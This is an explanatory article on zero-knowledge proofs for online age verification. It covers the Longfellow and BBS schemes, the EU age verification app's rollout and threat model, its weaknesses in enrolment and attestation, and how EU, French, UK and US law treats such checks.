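To claim a total of 12, the phone would have had to send a false line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line almost certainly gives the wrong value at the website's random *x*. The phone would then have to make another false claim in the next step, and the website would detect the error in the last one. In the real system, each random number comes from a set of at least 2¹²⁸ values, so the chance that a false total passes is negligible.

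Sumcheck alone would leak information about the secret inputs, so the phone commits to its messages instead of sending them openly. It then uses a second system, Ligero, to prove that the hidden messages would pass sumcheck's checks. The phone also derives the "random" choices by hashing what it has committed to so far, which lets it send the whole proof without waiting for the website to reply.

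Signatures and hashes suit different kinds of arithmetic. Frigo and shelat therefore split the proof into two parts, each using the arithmetic that suits it, and add a check that both parts use the same secret values. Without this check, a dishonest phone could combine the signature from one credential with the contents of another.

A Pixel 6 Pro, a phone from 2021, took 1.17 seconds to make the proof for an mdoc credential. It spent most of this time hashing the signed list, which can be up to 2,231 bytes long. A version for a simplified credential of 183 bytes took 0.47 seconds and produced a proof of 291 kB, about the size of a photograph on a web page. In a later talk, *ZK Credentials from ECDSA* (2025), Frigo and shelat explained that they had chosen to reduce the phone's work rather than the website's, because websites run on much more powerful computers.

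Longfellow also needs no secret setup. A setup ceremony for age checks would have to satisfy every issuer and website that relied on it, and Binance could not easily organise one even for a single exchange.

Issuers do not have to change anything, because the circuit checks the signatures and format they already produce. An issuer cannot tell from the enrolment whether Eva's phone will use zero-knowledge proofs. If a website doesn't support them, the app can show the credential itself instead, but the issuer and the website could then trace her again.

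### BBS, Crescent and the limits of phone hardware

Cryptographers have known for decades how to make anonymous credentials. The best-known modern method, BBS, uses a signature designed for zero-knowledge proofs, so the holder can prove they have the issuer's signature with a short calculation and no large circuit. Frigo and shelat measured a BBS+ proof at about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary computer, roughly six times faster than their own proof of a single ECDSA signature.

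Crescent, from researchers at Microsoft, takes the same approach as Longfellow and works with existing credentials. According to eID Privacy (2025), it combines three proof systems, including Groth16, which Binance used. The phone makes one proof in advance and disguises it differently for each use.

The EU compared these options in an annex to its blueprint, the EU's *Zero Knowledge Proofs for the Age Verification Solution*:

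| Scheme | Works with phones' ECDSA keys | Peer-reviewed, ideally with standard algorithms | Little change to existing systems | Can prove that the credential is in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBS+ | No | Yes | No | With reservations |
| BBS+ with an ECDSA device key | Yes | Yes | No | With reservations |
| BBS+ without pairings | Yes | Yes | No | With reservations |
| Longfellow | Yes | With reservations | Yes | Yes |
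| Crescent | Yes | With reservations | Yes | Yes |

Plain BBS+ fails the first test because of the secure chip that holds the device key. The chip is small, hard to update after the phone is sold, and limited to a few signature schemes. Lehmann reports that the only suitable one for identity wallets is ECDSA on the P-256 curve. BBS uses a different type of curve, with an extra operation called a pairing, and the chips cannot sign on it. The app could keep a BBS key in the phone's ordinary memory instead, but then Eva could copy the key and the credential to any number of phones.

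However, the chip does not have to make the zero-knowledge proof. It only has to sign the website's random number with ECDSA. The phone's main processor can then prove that the signature is valid without revealing it, which is how Longfellow works. An issuer could therefore sign credentials with BBS while phones continued to use ECDSA. Lehmann gives these rough estimates:

| Issuer's signature | Phone's signature | Time | Size of proof |
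|---|---|---|---|
| BBS | A new scheme that needs new chips | 10 milliseconds | 1 kB |
| BBS | ECDSA | 400 milliseconds | 175 kB |
| ECDSA | ECDSA, as in Longfellow | 400 milliseconds | 300 kB |

Lehmann adds that newer work on the mixed design has cut the proof to 1.5 kB.

The EU chose Longfellow even though Crescent got identical marks in the EU's table. The EU cited Longfellow's compatibility with existing credentials, but Crescent is compatible with them too. Longfellow's clearest advantage is that it doesn't need the secret setup Groth16 requires.

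The choice between Longfellow and BBS depends mainly on whether issuers can change their equipment. Frigo and shelat concluded from informal interviews that issuers are unwilling or unable to change it. ISRG adds that government security agencies have not approved the schemes best suited to zero-knowledge proofs, and that replacing every existing licence and passport would take years. Lehmann disagrees about the issuers, arguing that they sign on something like a secure server, which is far easier to upgrade than millions of phones, and that age checks do not always need the highest level of security.

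Lehmann's argument is stronger for age credentials than for driving licences, because many countries are building their age-credential services from scratch. But the EU wanted a solution quickly and had already designed its systems around ECDSA, which made Longfellow easier to add.

That convenience requires a complex circuit, because Longfellow has to check two signatures, compute hashes and find the right field in a long document. One missing constraint, like the one Hornby found in Zcash, could let people without a credential prove they were over 18. More experts are now examining the design. ISRG has written a second version of the software, and Lehmann reports that the European standards body ETSI is working on standards for both Longfellow's approach and the mix of BBS and ECDSA.

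A quantum computer that broke today's signatures would let people forge credentials under either approach, but it would not reveal who had made earlier zero-knowledge proofs.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that a trusted issuer signed "over 18: yes" for a key that this phone can use, but not that the issuer was right. If Eva's 15-year-old brother enrolled with her passport and the issuer didn't notice, his proofs would be as valid as hers.

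The EU wants the app to prevent this by checking the passport chip's signature and comparing the photo with a live image of the user's face. But its template app does not include the face comparison, and it leaves each country to check that the passport is authentic. When the app does these checks on the phone and sends the issuer no personal data, the issuer also has to trust the app. The issuer can ask for a device attestation, in which the phone's operating system confirms that the app is genuine. This method hides Eva's identity from the issuer but makes a false enrolment harder for the issuer to detect.

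The proof also doesn't show who is looking at the screen. The app asks for a PIN or fingerprint before each use, but Eva's brother may know her PIN. He could also open a website on his laptop and send the QR code to an adult friend, who scans it and approves the request. The EU recommends that the phone and the laptop be close together when someone uses a QR code, which would block a distant friend but not one in the same room.

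Zero-knowledge proofs could make this kind of help easier to sell. Suppose an adult charges teenagers one euro to pass an age check for them. With single-use credentials, the adult has to enrol again after every 30 customers, but with one reusable credential they could serve thousands, and no website could tell that the proofs came from one phone. Frigo and shelat call large-scale abuse the "most critical impediment" to anonymous credentials. Their main defence is the secure chip, which prevents people from copying a credential but not from answering requests for someone else.

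### Cancelling a credential that nobody can recognise

An issuer may want to revoke a credential, for example if it discovers a false enrolment or someone steals the phone. Issuers usually give each credential a number and publish a list of which numbers are still valid. One sample credential in the EU's profile has the number 450. But if Eva's credential has that number and she shows it to websites, they can recognise her by it.

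Issuing credentials in batches does not solve this problem. The issuer could give each of Eva's 30 credentials a different number, but to cancel them all it would have to keep a list of which 30 were hers, and that list would let it trace her.

The EU therefore lets credentials expire within three months instead of revoking them. This is easier to justify for age than for a driving licence, because an adult never becomes a minor again. But a wrongly issued credential can keep working for up to three months.

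A zero-knowledge proof can show that a credential is not on the list of revoked ones without revealing its number. W3C's *CCG Weekly* minutes of 29 April 2025, from a group that works on web credentials, describe one method, in which the issuer signs pairs of neighbouring revoked numbers. If the issuer has revoked numbers 100, 250 and 900, it signs the pairs (100, 250) and (250, 900). If Eva's number is 400, her phone proves that it knows a signed pair with one number below hers and one above, without revealing any of the three. The holder of number 250 cannot do this, because no signed pair has 250 strictly between its numbers. The issuer has to date the pairs and replace them regularly, or the holder of a revoked credential could keep using an old pair.

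Checking the extra signature would probably add little time. In Frigo and shelat's tests on the Pixel phone, a proof of three ECDSA signatures took 152 milliseconds, compared with 120 for two. But they had not yet tested revocation itself.

This method works only if the issuer knows which number to revoke. The issuer can find the number when Eva reports her phone stolen, but not when a website suspects that an adult is passing age checks on behalf of teenagers. The website has only anonymous proofs, which can't be traced to a credential. Any feature that let the website identify the dishonest adult would also let it identify Eva.

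One compromise is a pseudonym for each website. The issuer puts a secret number in the credential, and the phone calculates:

pseudonym = F(secret number, website's name)

F is a function whose results look random to anyone without the secret number. The phone proves that it calculated the pseudonym correctly. A website that saw one pseudonym a thousand times in a day could block it. Two websites would see different pseudonyms for the same person. Lehmann lists pseudonyms among the features that anonymous credentials can support, but they are not among the four conditions in the EU's circuit. Even with pseudonyms, the adult who sells age checks could serve a few teenagers on each of many websites, and every website would recognise Eva when she came back.

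## What happened when zero-knowledge age checks were deployed?

Zero-knowledge age checks reached phones in 2025, but the EU's version was still in pilots in November 2026. The main problems researchers have found are with how people enrol, who is holding the phone and whether websites ask for a proof at all, rather than with the proof itself.

### Who can use them

In April 2025 Google announced zero-knowledge age checks for Google Wallet, its app for payment cards and digital IDs, and named the dating app Bumble as a partner. On 3 July it open-sourced Longfellow, the library behind them. Stapelberg (2025), in *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*, linked the release to age checks in the EU and to Google's partnership with Sparkasse, a group of German savings banks. Google does not appear to have published how many people use the feature.

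The European Commission released its own blueprint in the same month and began a pilot. According to the Commission's *Blueprint age verification solution help protect minors online*, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain were the first countries to adapt it. Cyprus and Ireland have since joined them.

The Privacy Dad's *A First Look at the EU Age Verification App* quotes the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, as saying on 15 April 2026 that the app was "technically ready and soon available for citizens to use". It was ready only for governments to start adapting. The Commission publishes sample code that each country has to finish, and its *Threat Model* describes that code as "not a production-ready service".

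In September the European Commission expected the app to be available across the EU by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026). That now looks optimistic, because a November update to the Commission's technical website for the project, *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, still listed all seven countries as piloting the app, although it added instructions for testing the Danish and French versions.

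Denmark's national app, AltID, launched on 3 June 2026, and more than 230,000 people had downloaded it by 23 July, according to B.T.'s *På under tre uger* (2026). The Agency for Digital Government's *AltID is the official Danish app for IDs and credentials* says that anyone aged 13 or over with a Danish personal number and electronic ID can use it, though for now only in Denmark. The agency told B.T. that it deliberately does not record users' identities or ages. This protects them, but the agency therefore cannot tell how many are teenagers.

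Biometric Update's *Denmark launches AltID digital wallet for proof of age, identity* describes AltID's age check as a zero-knowledge proof. This may be right, but people often use the term for any check that reveals only a yes or no, so we can't tell from this description which kind of credential a Danish phone sends.

*4,8 millioner danske rammes af nyt tiltag på MobilePay* (Frølich, 2026) gives a much larger number for MobilePay, a Danish payment app that added an age proof on 20 October 2026. The app has almost 4.8 million users who can use the proof, but that isn't the number who have used it. The first places to accept it were to be nightlife venues and the supermarket chain Rema 1000. Staff there can also look at the customer, so checking age is easier for them than for a website, which receives only the proof.

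Comparable figures for the other six pilot countries do not seem to be public.

### From optional to mandatory

The first version of the EU's age verification app had no zero-knowledge proofs. In *Commission makes available age verification blueprint*, the European Commission promised them as a later improvement. According to Yivi's *If the European Age Verification app launches today, it will be broken*, the specification's reason was that the extra complexity "could hinder the rapid adoption of the solution". Yivi offers a competing wallet that already uses zero-knowledge proofs, so it has a commercial interest in criticising the EU's app, but anyone can check its findings against the public code.

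The second version followed in October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission releases enhanced second version age verification blueprint* explains that this version let people enrol with a passport or identity card. Biometric Update's *EU updates age verification blueprint app amid debate on social media restrictions* reported that zero-knowledge proofs should arrive by the end of that year.

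Even then, the specification did not require zero-knowledge proofs. It said that apps and websites "SHOULD" support them, which in technical standards is a recommendation, whereas "SHALL" would have made it a requirement. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, criticised this wording in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*. Copies of the older text still circulate, including one of the European Commission's *ANNEX A*, and may lead readers to think the proofs are still optional.

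By April 2026 the code for zero-knowledge proofs existed, but ordinary users could not benefit from it. Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app* reported that the proofs were ready to activate on Android phones but unfinished on iPhones. Yivi examined the Android code and found that only a demonstration version of the app could make the proofs. The EU's sample software for websites could not read them, so even users of the demonstration app had to send the plain credential. TechRepublic's *EU Declares New Digital Age Verification App Ready for Deployment* reported that the Commission nevertheless told the public the app was "completely anonymous: users cannot be tracked". For a plain credential, that was true only if the issuer kept no record of the signatures it issued.

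In August 2026 the European Commission made zero-knowledge proofs mandatory and kept the plain credential as a fallback, according to that month's edition of its *EU Age Verification Blueprint*. The case for relying on these proofs had also become stronger. An earlier annex had called the software a beta version without peer review, but by the time of the threat model, a journal had published Frigo and shelat's design, and the security firm Trail of Bits, ISRG and a panel of academics had each reviewed it. The reviewers found some problems, which later releases fixed.

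Zero-knowledge proofs are "mandatory" only in the sense that the app must use one wherever the phone supports it. Websites must accept both zero-knowledge and plain credentials.

### What the fallback does to privacy

Suppose Eva's phone uses a zero-knowledge proof for 40 of her 45 age checks and the plain credential for the other five. If her bank kept copies of the credentials it issued, and the five websites send the bank what they received, it can identify her in those five checks but not in the other 40.

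If Eva uses a plain credential just once, to open an account under a false name, the bank can link her real name to the account and to everything she later does with it.

Eva may not be able to prevent this. According to the European Commission's *How it works*, zero-knowledge proofs are available only when the app supports them and the website contacts the app through the Digital Credentials API, a fairly new browser feature. A website that uses the older method, a special link that opens the app, gets the plain credential. Eva's privacy therefore depends partly on the website, which may be what she wants protection from. The app could at least warn her before it sends the plain credential, so that she could decide whether to continue.

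The European Commission's underlying analysis rated the threat of issuers and websites working together as high. The published threat model rates the remaining risk as low, because an issuer would have to break the rules deliberately and a website would have to help. But the same entry mentions a "compelled" issuer. An issuer that starts keeping records under a court order is not breaking the law, and state supervision would offer little protection if the state wanted the records.

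The fallback to plain credentials lets people use the app even if their phones cannot make zero-knowledge proofs. If someone found a serious flaw in the proof system, like the one Hornby found in Zcash, websites could also stop accepting zero-knowledge proofs and continue with plain credentials. Every user would then lose the stronger protection at the same time.

The same could happen without a flaw in the mathematics. Websites accept only proofs made with an approved circuit, and they get the list of these circuits from the organisation that runs the scheme. A website that cannot get the list may have to use the fallback. The Commission accepts this because an outage would weaken privacy but would not stop the age checks.

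### What went wrong, link by link

Sofía Celi, a cryptographer at Brave, examines the full system around such proofs in the talk *When ZKPs aren't enough and what it means for age verification policy*. The EU app's record supports that approach. The four links in the table are the conditions under which a valid proof shows that someone has complied with a rule. For age checks, full inclusion means that everyone who should be checked is checked.

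| Link | Problem | The Commission's response |
|---|---|---|
| True inputs | An issuer could not tell whether a phone had really checked a passport | Countries must replace this method of enrolment |
| True inputs | Somebody other than the owner uses the phone | A PIN or fingerprint before every proof |
| Full inclusion | Visitors hide their location, so the website does not ask for proof | None in the threat model |
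| Sound proof | Reviewers found problems in the new cryptographic software | Fixes in later releases |
| A checker who can act | The EU's sample website software could not read zero-knowledge proofs | Websites must now accept them |

**Passport checks on the phone.** When the app checked Eva's passport on her phone, the issuer had to trust the result. Yivi pointed out that someone who controlled the phone could report a check that never happened, and the issuer would then sign a valid credential with a false age.

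Yivi traced this to two conflicting requirements. The issuer had to establish a person's age to a "substantial" level of assurance, a legal standard for electronic identity. But under this method, the app was not supposed to send the issuer any personal information about the user. Without evidence, an issuer cannot meet the first requirement.

To prevent a phone from submitting a false date of birth, Yivi sends the passport's signed data to the issuer, which checks the government's signature, calculates Eva's age and deletes everything else. The phone cannot forge the signature, but the issuer receives Eva's name, nationality, date of birth and passport number, at least briefly. Her photo can stay on the phone, but then the issuer has no independent evidence that the person enrolling is the person in the passport.

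The European Commission now accepts Yivi's central point. According to the threat model, the phone's owner can manipulate the check, the issuer gets no independent evidence, and the method does not reach the required level. Countries must instead use an electronic ID or a passport check that involves the issuer's own servers, so the private method of enrolment is no longer suitable for a finished app. Issuers will usually know who their users are, which makes it more important that later visits use zero-knowledge proofs.

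**PINs and stored data.** After the April announcement, the security consultant Paul Moore reported weaknesses in how the app stored data on the phone and protected its PIN. If the PIN protection fails, anyone who picks up Eva's phone may be able to use it to pass as over 18.

The threat model includes several protections against this. The app has its own PIN, so unlocking the phone does not unlock the app, and each wrong guess makes the wait before the next one longer. The Commission says security testers have confirmed these delays. The app must also keep its keys in the phone's secure hardware, if the phone has it. Some older phones don't, and the Commission decided that excluding their owners would be worse than accepting the risk of copying. The Commission leaves other choices to each country, including how many guesses to allow.

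None of this stops Eva's 15-year-old brother from passing an age check on her phone if he knows her PIN. She could also enrol on his phone with her own identity and let him choose the PIN, after which he would not need her help. With some electronic IDs, he could enrol using her login details without her being there.

The Commission could prevent this by scanning the user's face at every age check, but rejected the idea as a disproportionate invasion of privacy. It aims instead to stop people from selling such help on a large scale. The Digital Credentials API checks that the phone is near the computer, and issuers should limit how many batches one person can obtain.

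The Commission also says that issuing single-use credentials in batches of about 30 limits abuse. But elsewhere in the threat model it describes single use as a feature of plain credentials, so this limit doesn't seem to apply to zero-knowledge proofs unless an app's developers add a counter. The limit on batches per person still applies, but an issuer can enforce it only by keeping some record of who has enrolled. The Commission suggests pseudonymous records that expire after a set time.

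**Location masking.** Websites often apply a country's age rules only to visitors who appear to be there. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a person's traffic through a computer somewhere else, so a teenager in Paris can appear to be in a country without age checks and may never be asked for proof, however good the proof system is.

Using a VPN to avoid age checks seems to be popular. When the UK began to enforce age checks for pornography in July 2025, the VPN company Proton reported that sign-ups from the UK had risen by more than 1,400%. That figure does not show how many of the new customers were children. Many adults may have signed up to avoid handing over an identity document or a video of their face, and some of them might have complied with a check that revealed less.

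None of the 24 threats in the threat model concerns location masking. This is consistent with the model's scope, which covers the app but not websites' legal duties. An EU-wide rule would remove the benefit of pretending to be in another EU country, but users could still benefit from pretending to be outside the EU.

The Commission rates the remaining risk as medium for nine of the 24 threats, low for eleven and none for four. Most of the ways for a minor to get round the check are rated medium, while tracking by websites, tracing by issuers and leaks during enrolment are rated low. By the Commission's own assessment, then, the system protects adults' privacy better than it keeps minors out. For 20 of the 24 threats, the rating holds only if the organisation running the national app has added further protections and set them up correctly.

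### Relying on Google and Apple

An issuer that signs credentials for a tampered app could end up supplying teenagers on a large scale. The older profile left out any check that the app was genuine. The August revision added one, which typically works like this:

1. Google or Apple provides a device attestation, confirming that the phone is running an unmodified copy of the app. Google's service is called Play Integrity and Apple's is called App Attest.
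2. The organisation that publishes the app checks this and signs its own statement, which is valid for less than 24 hours.
3. The issuer checks the signature on that statement before it issues any credentials.

The European Commission's sample issuer software already supports statements of this kind.

This makes large-scale cheating more expensive, because somebody who pays adults to enrol for teenagers needs a real phone for each enrolment instead of simulating thousands on one computer. But the new check also gives thieves another key to steal, the publisher's signing key. A thief who obtained it could make simulated phones look genuine to every issuer until the Commission withdrew the matching certificate.

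Yivi argues that device attestation does not solve the problem with passports. Attestation can confirm that the app is genuine and that the owner has not disabled the phone's security. But the owner may still be able to change what the app sends, so attestation cannot confirm that the app read a passport or that the date of birth is correct. The Commission seems to agree, since it requires better passport checks as well as device attestation.

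It also reveals information to Google and Apple. According to Yivi, Google can learn that somebody uses the age app, when they use it and which Google account the phone belongs to. Apple learns that the app is in use and receives a disguised identifier for the device. If the app asked for a device attestation only when Eva collects new credentials, Google and Apple would see a few events a year and would not learn which websites she visits. But they would still learn information that the EU's design is otherwise meant to keep from everyone except the issuer.

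Some people could lose access altogether. Yivi gives the example of GrapheneOS, a version of Android for people who want to avoid Google's services. Its users chose it for privacy but could be shut out of a privacy-preserving age check. EDRi also mentions people who lack identity documents or a suitable smartphone, or who refuse facial recognition.

The Commission does not strictly require these two services. It calls them an example of a suitable mechanism in one place, and lets an issuer and an app publisher agree on another that gives equal assurance. But it also names both in its list of mandatory duties for national apps, so most countries will probably use them. Two American companies would then have a large say in which phones Europeans can use to prove their age. That is hard to justify for a check that many teenagers can avoid with a VPN or an older sibling's help. It would be easier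 to justify if organised resale of credentials became common, because that is the abuse device attestation is best at preventing.

### Do age checks keep children out?

The EU's app is too new to judge, so the evidence comes from countries with other kinds of age checks. Most of these checks don't use zero-knowledge proofs. They usually require a photo of an identity document, estimate age from a face, or infer it from how somebody uses an account.

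Australia has gone furthest with social media. Since December 2025 it has required large platforms to keep out people under 16, but the law does not prescribe a method, and the government did not build its own app. In January 2026 Australia's online safety regulator announced that platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts. That figure does not measure how many of those children opened new accounts.

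A test reported by Reuters suggests this would have been easy. Testers created 50 accounts that gave the user's age as 16, and the platforms did not ask for proof of age on any of them. A 14-year-old who entered a false date of birth would presumably not have been asked either. The platforms might have caught some of these accounts later from the way people used them, and 50 accounts is a small sample. Still, this is a poor result for a law whose main purpose is to check ages. Australia has since doubled the maximum fines and threatened to take platforms to court.

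The platforms never asked for a proof, so this failure had nothing to do with the proof's quality. Social media companies lose users when they turn people away, so they have little reason to ask unless a regulator makes them. A free app that works in every EU country would take away their argument that age checks are too difficult or too intrusive. Von der Leyen made this point when she said there were "no more excuses". But a regulator would still have to test what the platforms do, perhaps with trial accounts like those in Australia.

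The Commission wants to give the app a larger role. In September 2026 it proposed the Kids Act, which would ban children under 13 from social media and require accounts supervised by parents until 15. According to Burt (2026), in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*, the rules would also cover app stores, games and AI services, and the EU's digital identity wallets would be the long-term way to check ages. Platforms that broke the rules could be fined up to 6% of their global turnover.

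The supervised accounts would need a new kind of proof. The app can currently show that Eva is over 18, but not that she is the mother of a particular 13-year-old. Custody would be harder to prove than age, because it can change when parents separate and a passport chip does not record it. *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Germany is among the countries with doubts about proofs of parental custody. Estonia opposes age limits altogether.

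### What happens when websites collect documents

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a company that handled its customer support. Discord said the hackers might have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, who had sent them in to challenge Discord's decisions about their age.

If those users had been able to prove their age with the EU's app, Discord and its contractor would have received confirmation that they were over 18 and would have had no documents to lose. A plain credential would have protected the users as well as a zero-knowledge proof, because neither contains a name or photo. The zero-knowledge proof would offer more protection only if hackers stole both a website's records and an issuer's and tried to match the two.

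Someone still has to see Eva's documents or rely on an earlier check. With the EU's app, an issuer does this once per enrolment, so each website that asks for her age does not have to. But an issuer that kept passport scans could lose far more of them at once than Discord's contractor did. The European Commission therefore tells issuers to limit what they keep, for example by deleting document images as soon as they have issued the credentials. The risk is smallest when the issuer is a bank or public agency that already holds Eva's identity data, because enrolment then adds little for a thief to steal.

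## Does the law require zero-knowledge age checks, or only permit them?

Most laws on age checks permit zero-knowledge proofs without requiring them. The EU comes closest to requiring them. A 2024 regulation requires unlinkability in the EU's digital identity wallets, but the technical rules for those wallets only recommend the cryptography that would fully provide it. The EU's separate age app has had a stricter rule since August 2026, but no country has to adopt the app.

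### What the wallet regulation demands

Regulation 2024/1183 requires every EU country to offer its residents a free identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is a phone app that stores official documents and shows them to companies and public agencies. Article 5a(16) limits what its technical design may reveal. The design must not let issuers, or anyone else, obtain data that would allow them to track or link a person's uses of a credential, unless that person explicitly agrees. Where people don't need to identify themselves, it must also "enable privacy preserving techniques which ensure unlinkability". (Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis (2026), in *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet*, point out that the law originally demanded "unlikeability", which the EU corrected in April 2025.)

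The Regulation mentions zero-knowledge proofs in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. The recital encourages countries to build these proofs into wallets, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

The binding text might still require zero-knowledge age checks, depending on what it means by a design that doesn't let anyone track people. With ordinary signatures, even in batches, Eva's bank could still trace her if it kept copies and a website cooperated. Such signatures fail if the law requires tracking to be technically impossible, but they could pass if forbidding banks from keeping copies is enough.

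The strict reading seems closer to the text, because the rule applies to the technical design, not just to the bank's conduct. That reading would make zero-knowledge proofs compulsory in practice. Flamini and colleagues call anonymous credentials, which rely on such proofs, the "only path" to strong unlinkability when people use a credential repeatedly.

In a joint statement published by LOAD e.V. (2024), a German digital-rights association, civil-society groups said they might go to the European Court of Justice to challenge any implementing act that broke the Regulation. They also said they would have to warn the public not to use the wallet if the EU went ahead with its technical plans.

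### Why the technical framework says only "should"

Those plans are in the Architecture and Reference Framework, which describes how wallets from different countries can work together. The framework is not a law, but the Commission draws on it when writing binding rules. It says wallets "should" support zero-knowledge proofs.

In June 2024 a group of cryptographers, including Lehmann, told the Commission that the planned design could not meet the Regulation's privacy requirements. They recommended replacing the design's ordinary signatures with anonymous credentials such as BBS.

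The Commission had practical reasons for not requiring zero-knowledge proofs. So far, the wallet has mainly served to carry a national identity credential, which people might use to open a bank account. That credential must meet the EU's highest level of assurance and may use only cryptography on an agreed list. Zero-knowledge proofs were not on the list, and the secure chips in phones did not support the signatures that suit them best. Laboratories also had no agreed method for certifying a wallet. Caribou's *The State of Digital ID* likewise attributes the exclusion of zero-knowledge proofs to the list of approved signature technologies.

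These reasons are partly circular, since an unapproved method attracts little of the investment that would help it win approval. Moro argues in *So Many Anonymous Credentials, So Little Adoption* that neither disregard for privacy nor obstruction by companies fully explains the delay. New cryptography also has to fit into equipment, contracts and institutions built around older signatures.

By late 2026 the hardware reason had become much weaker, because zero-knowledge proofs can work with the ECDSA signatures that phone chips already make. Flamini and colleagues consider this problem solved and say standardisation is the remaining challenge. The Commission has started on standardisation, and the EU Digital Identity Wallet's *ARF Technical Specifications* scheduled a first draft on zero-knowledge proofs for 2025. But *SoK* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026) still describes current wallet proposals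 as relying on classic signatures such as ECDSA. Flamini and colleagues suggest that the framework's choice of technology falls far short of what the law wants to achieve.

The first wallets may therefore launch without the protection the strict reading requires. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (September 2026) reported that digital-rights groups had warned that the safeguards were not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

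*Response to ARF Discussion topics*, from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), suggests a way to avoid some of this delay by separating the uses in which people must identify themselves from those in which they must not. A bank needs Eva's name when she opens an account, so unlinkability would achieve little there, but a wine shop needs only her age. Flamini and colleagues make a similar distinction and conclude that age checks are the right place to start, because they need more privacy and less security than opening a bank account.

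### The Recommendation of April 2026

The European Commission started with age checks, but without a binding law. Its *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2026/1035*, adopted on 29 April 2026, asks each country to submit a plan by 30 June and make an age-check app available by 31 December. Countries can offer a separate app, build the function into their wallet, or do both.

The Recommendation treats selective disclosure as the minimum. An app should normally tell a website only "true" or "false". It should also protect people from tracking, with measures that include "the use of zero knowledge proofs", but this wording is in a recital, not among the numbered recommendations.

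The Commission adopted the Recommendation under Article 292 of the EU's main treaty. Recommendations are not legally binding, so a country did not break the law by missing the June deadline.

The Commission will have more influence through its planned EU Age Verification Scheme, which includes a public list of trusted issuers and another of trusted apps. Public bodies and private companies can apply to join either list, and the Commission will remove any issuer or app that stops meeting the requirements.

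The August version of the EU's blueprint requires an app to use a zero-knowledge proof wherever the phone supports it. If the final scheme adopts that version, a country could still build an app without such proofs, but the app would not qualify for the list, and websites that rely on the list could reject it. Zero-knowledge proofs would then be close to compulsory for app developers without any law naming them.

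It also depends on who checks the apps. The European Commission's *Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app* (2026) tells countries to ensure "independent third-party scrutiny" of cybersecurity. The Recommendation's numbered points are vaguer and say countries should cooperate with researchers and civil-society groups "where appropriate".

Even a zero-knowledge proof reveals more than the Recommendation suggests it should. According to the Recommendation, an app confirms a person's age "without revealing any other information". But the website still learns the issuer, which often gives away the person's country. Flamini and colleagues have designed a way to hide the issuer:

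1. The website publishes a list of issuers it trusts.
2. Eva's phone transforms her BBS credential so that it verifies under a new, random-looking public key.
3. The phone proves that this key is a disguised version of one on the list, without revealing which.

With 64 issuers, enough for two in each of the EU's 27 countries, this proof is less than 5 KB. However, the method relies on a property of BBS signatures, and the researchers warn that it does not work with the salted hashes in the EU's current credentials.

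### National apps and national laws

Several countries plan to put age checks in their own wallets instead of relying only on a separate EU app. Denmark already offers them through AltID. Germany's wallet, d-you, is due in January 2027, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Klappt das mit der digitalen Brieftasche?* (2026). If Germany relies on that wallet for age checks, it will miss the Commission's December date.

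Countries have less freedom to impose age checks on websites than to build apps. The Commission believes a country may set a minimum age for a service but may not add its own age-check duties for online platforms, because the EU's Digital Services Act already harmonises those duties. Yet the Recommendation also encourages countries to "mandate the use of" methods that conform to the EU scheme. These positions are compatible if the mandates cover only services outside the Act's platform rules, such as shops or sites that publish their own material, but the Recommendation doesn't state this limit.

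A separate EU directive requires countries to notify the Commission of draft technical rules for online services and then wait at least three months before adopting them. Under the Court of Justice's case law, a country that fails to comply cannot enforce the rule against individuals in its courts.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms that children can use to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect them. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets this to mean that platforms should verify age if they offer pornography, gambling or anything else for which the law sets a minimum age. It judges a method by whether it is accurate, reliable, robust, non-intrusive and non-discriminatory. A zero-knowledge proof does well on non-intrusiveness, but a platform can use another method that meets the criteria. In April 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that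 Meta had breached the Act, based on its failure to keep children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook rather than on its choice of technology.

The Commission proposed the Kids Act in September 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it. If it passes with identity wallets as the long-term way to check ages, the weak wording in the wallet framework will matter more. Users could move from an age app that must provide zero-knowledge proofs to a wallet whose technical rules only recommend them, unless the planned scheme applies the stricter rule to both.

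### France, the UK and the United States

France comes closer than most countries to requiring unlinkability in age checks. Since 2025 its media regulator, Arcom, has required pornography sites to offer at least one age check with "double anonymity". The site must not learn who the visitor is, and the company that confirms the visitor's age must not learn which site they are visiting. Iain Corby, head of the Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), a trade body, credits France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, with pioneering the idea.

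A zero-knowledge proof can satisfy this rule, but so can simpler methods. The EU's plain credential, for example, hides Eva's name from the site and the site from her bank, unless the site and the bank compare records. The basic form of double anonymity is therefore weaker than the strict reading of the EU's wallet regulation. Sites also only have to offer it as an option, so visitors may choose a less private method.

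The UK's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age checks for pornography. The regulator, Ofcom, judges whether a method is technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. Methods it says could qualify include digital identity wallets, matching a face to an identity document, and estimating age from a face. A zero-knowledge proof can qualify if the whole process around it meets these criteria, so careless enrolment could make it fail. Ofcom does not favour such proofs over other methods, and it leaves privacy mainly to data-protection law.

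About half of US states have some kind of online age-verification law, according to *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren't Age Verification Silver Bullets* (Barnett, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. Texas's law, which the US Supreme Court upheld in 2025, lets a pornography site ask for "digital identification" or use a commercial system that checks age from government documents or transaction records. The law defines digital identification as proof of a person's identity, which a zero-knowledge age proof is designed not to give. Such a proof probably fits better under the second option, as a system that checks age from a government document. The law bars the site from keeping identifying information but does not require it to choose a method that avoids collecting any.

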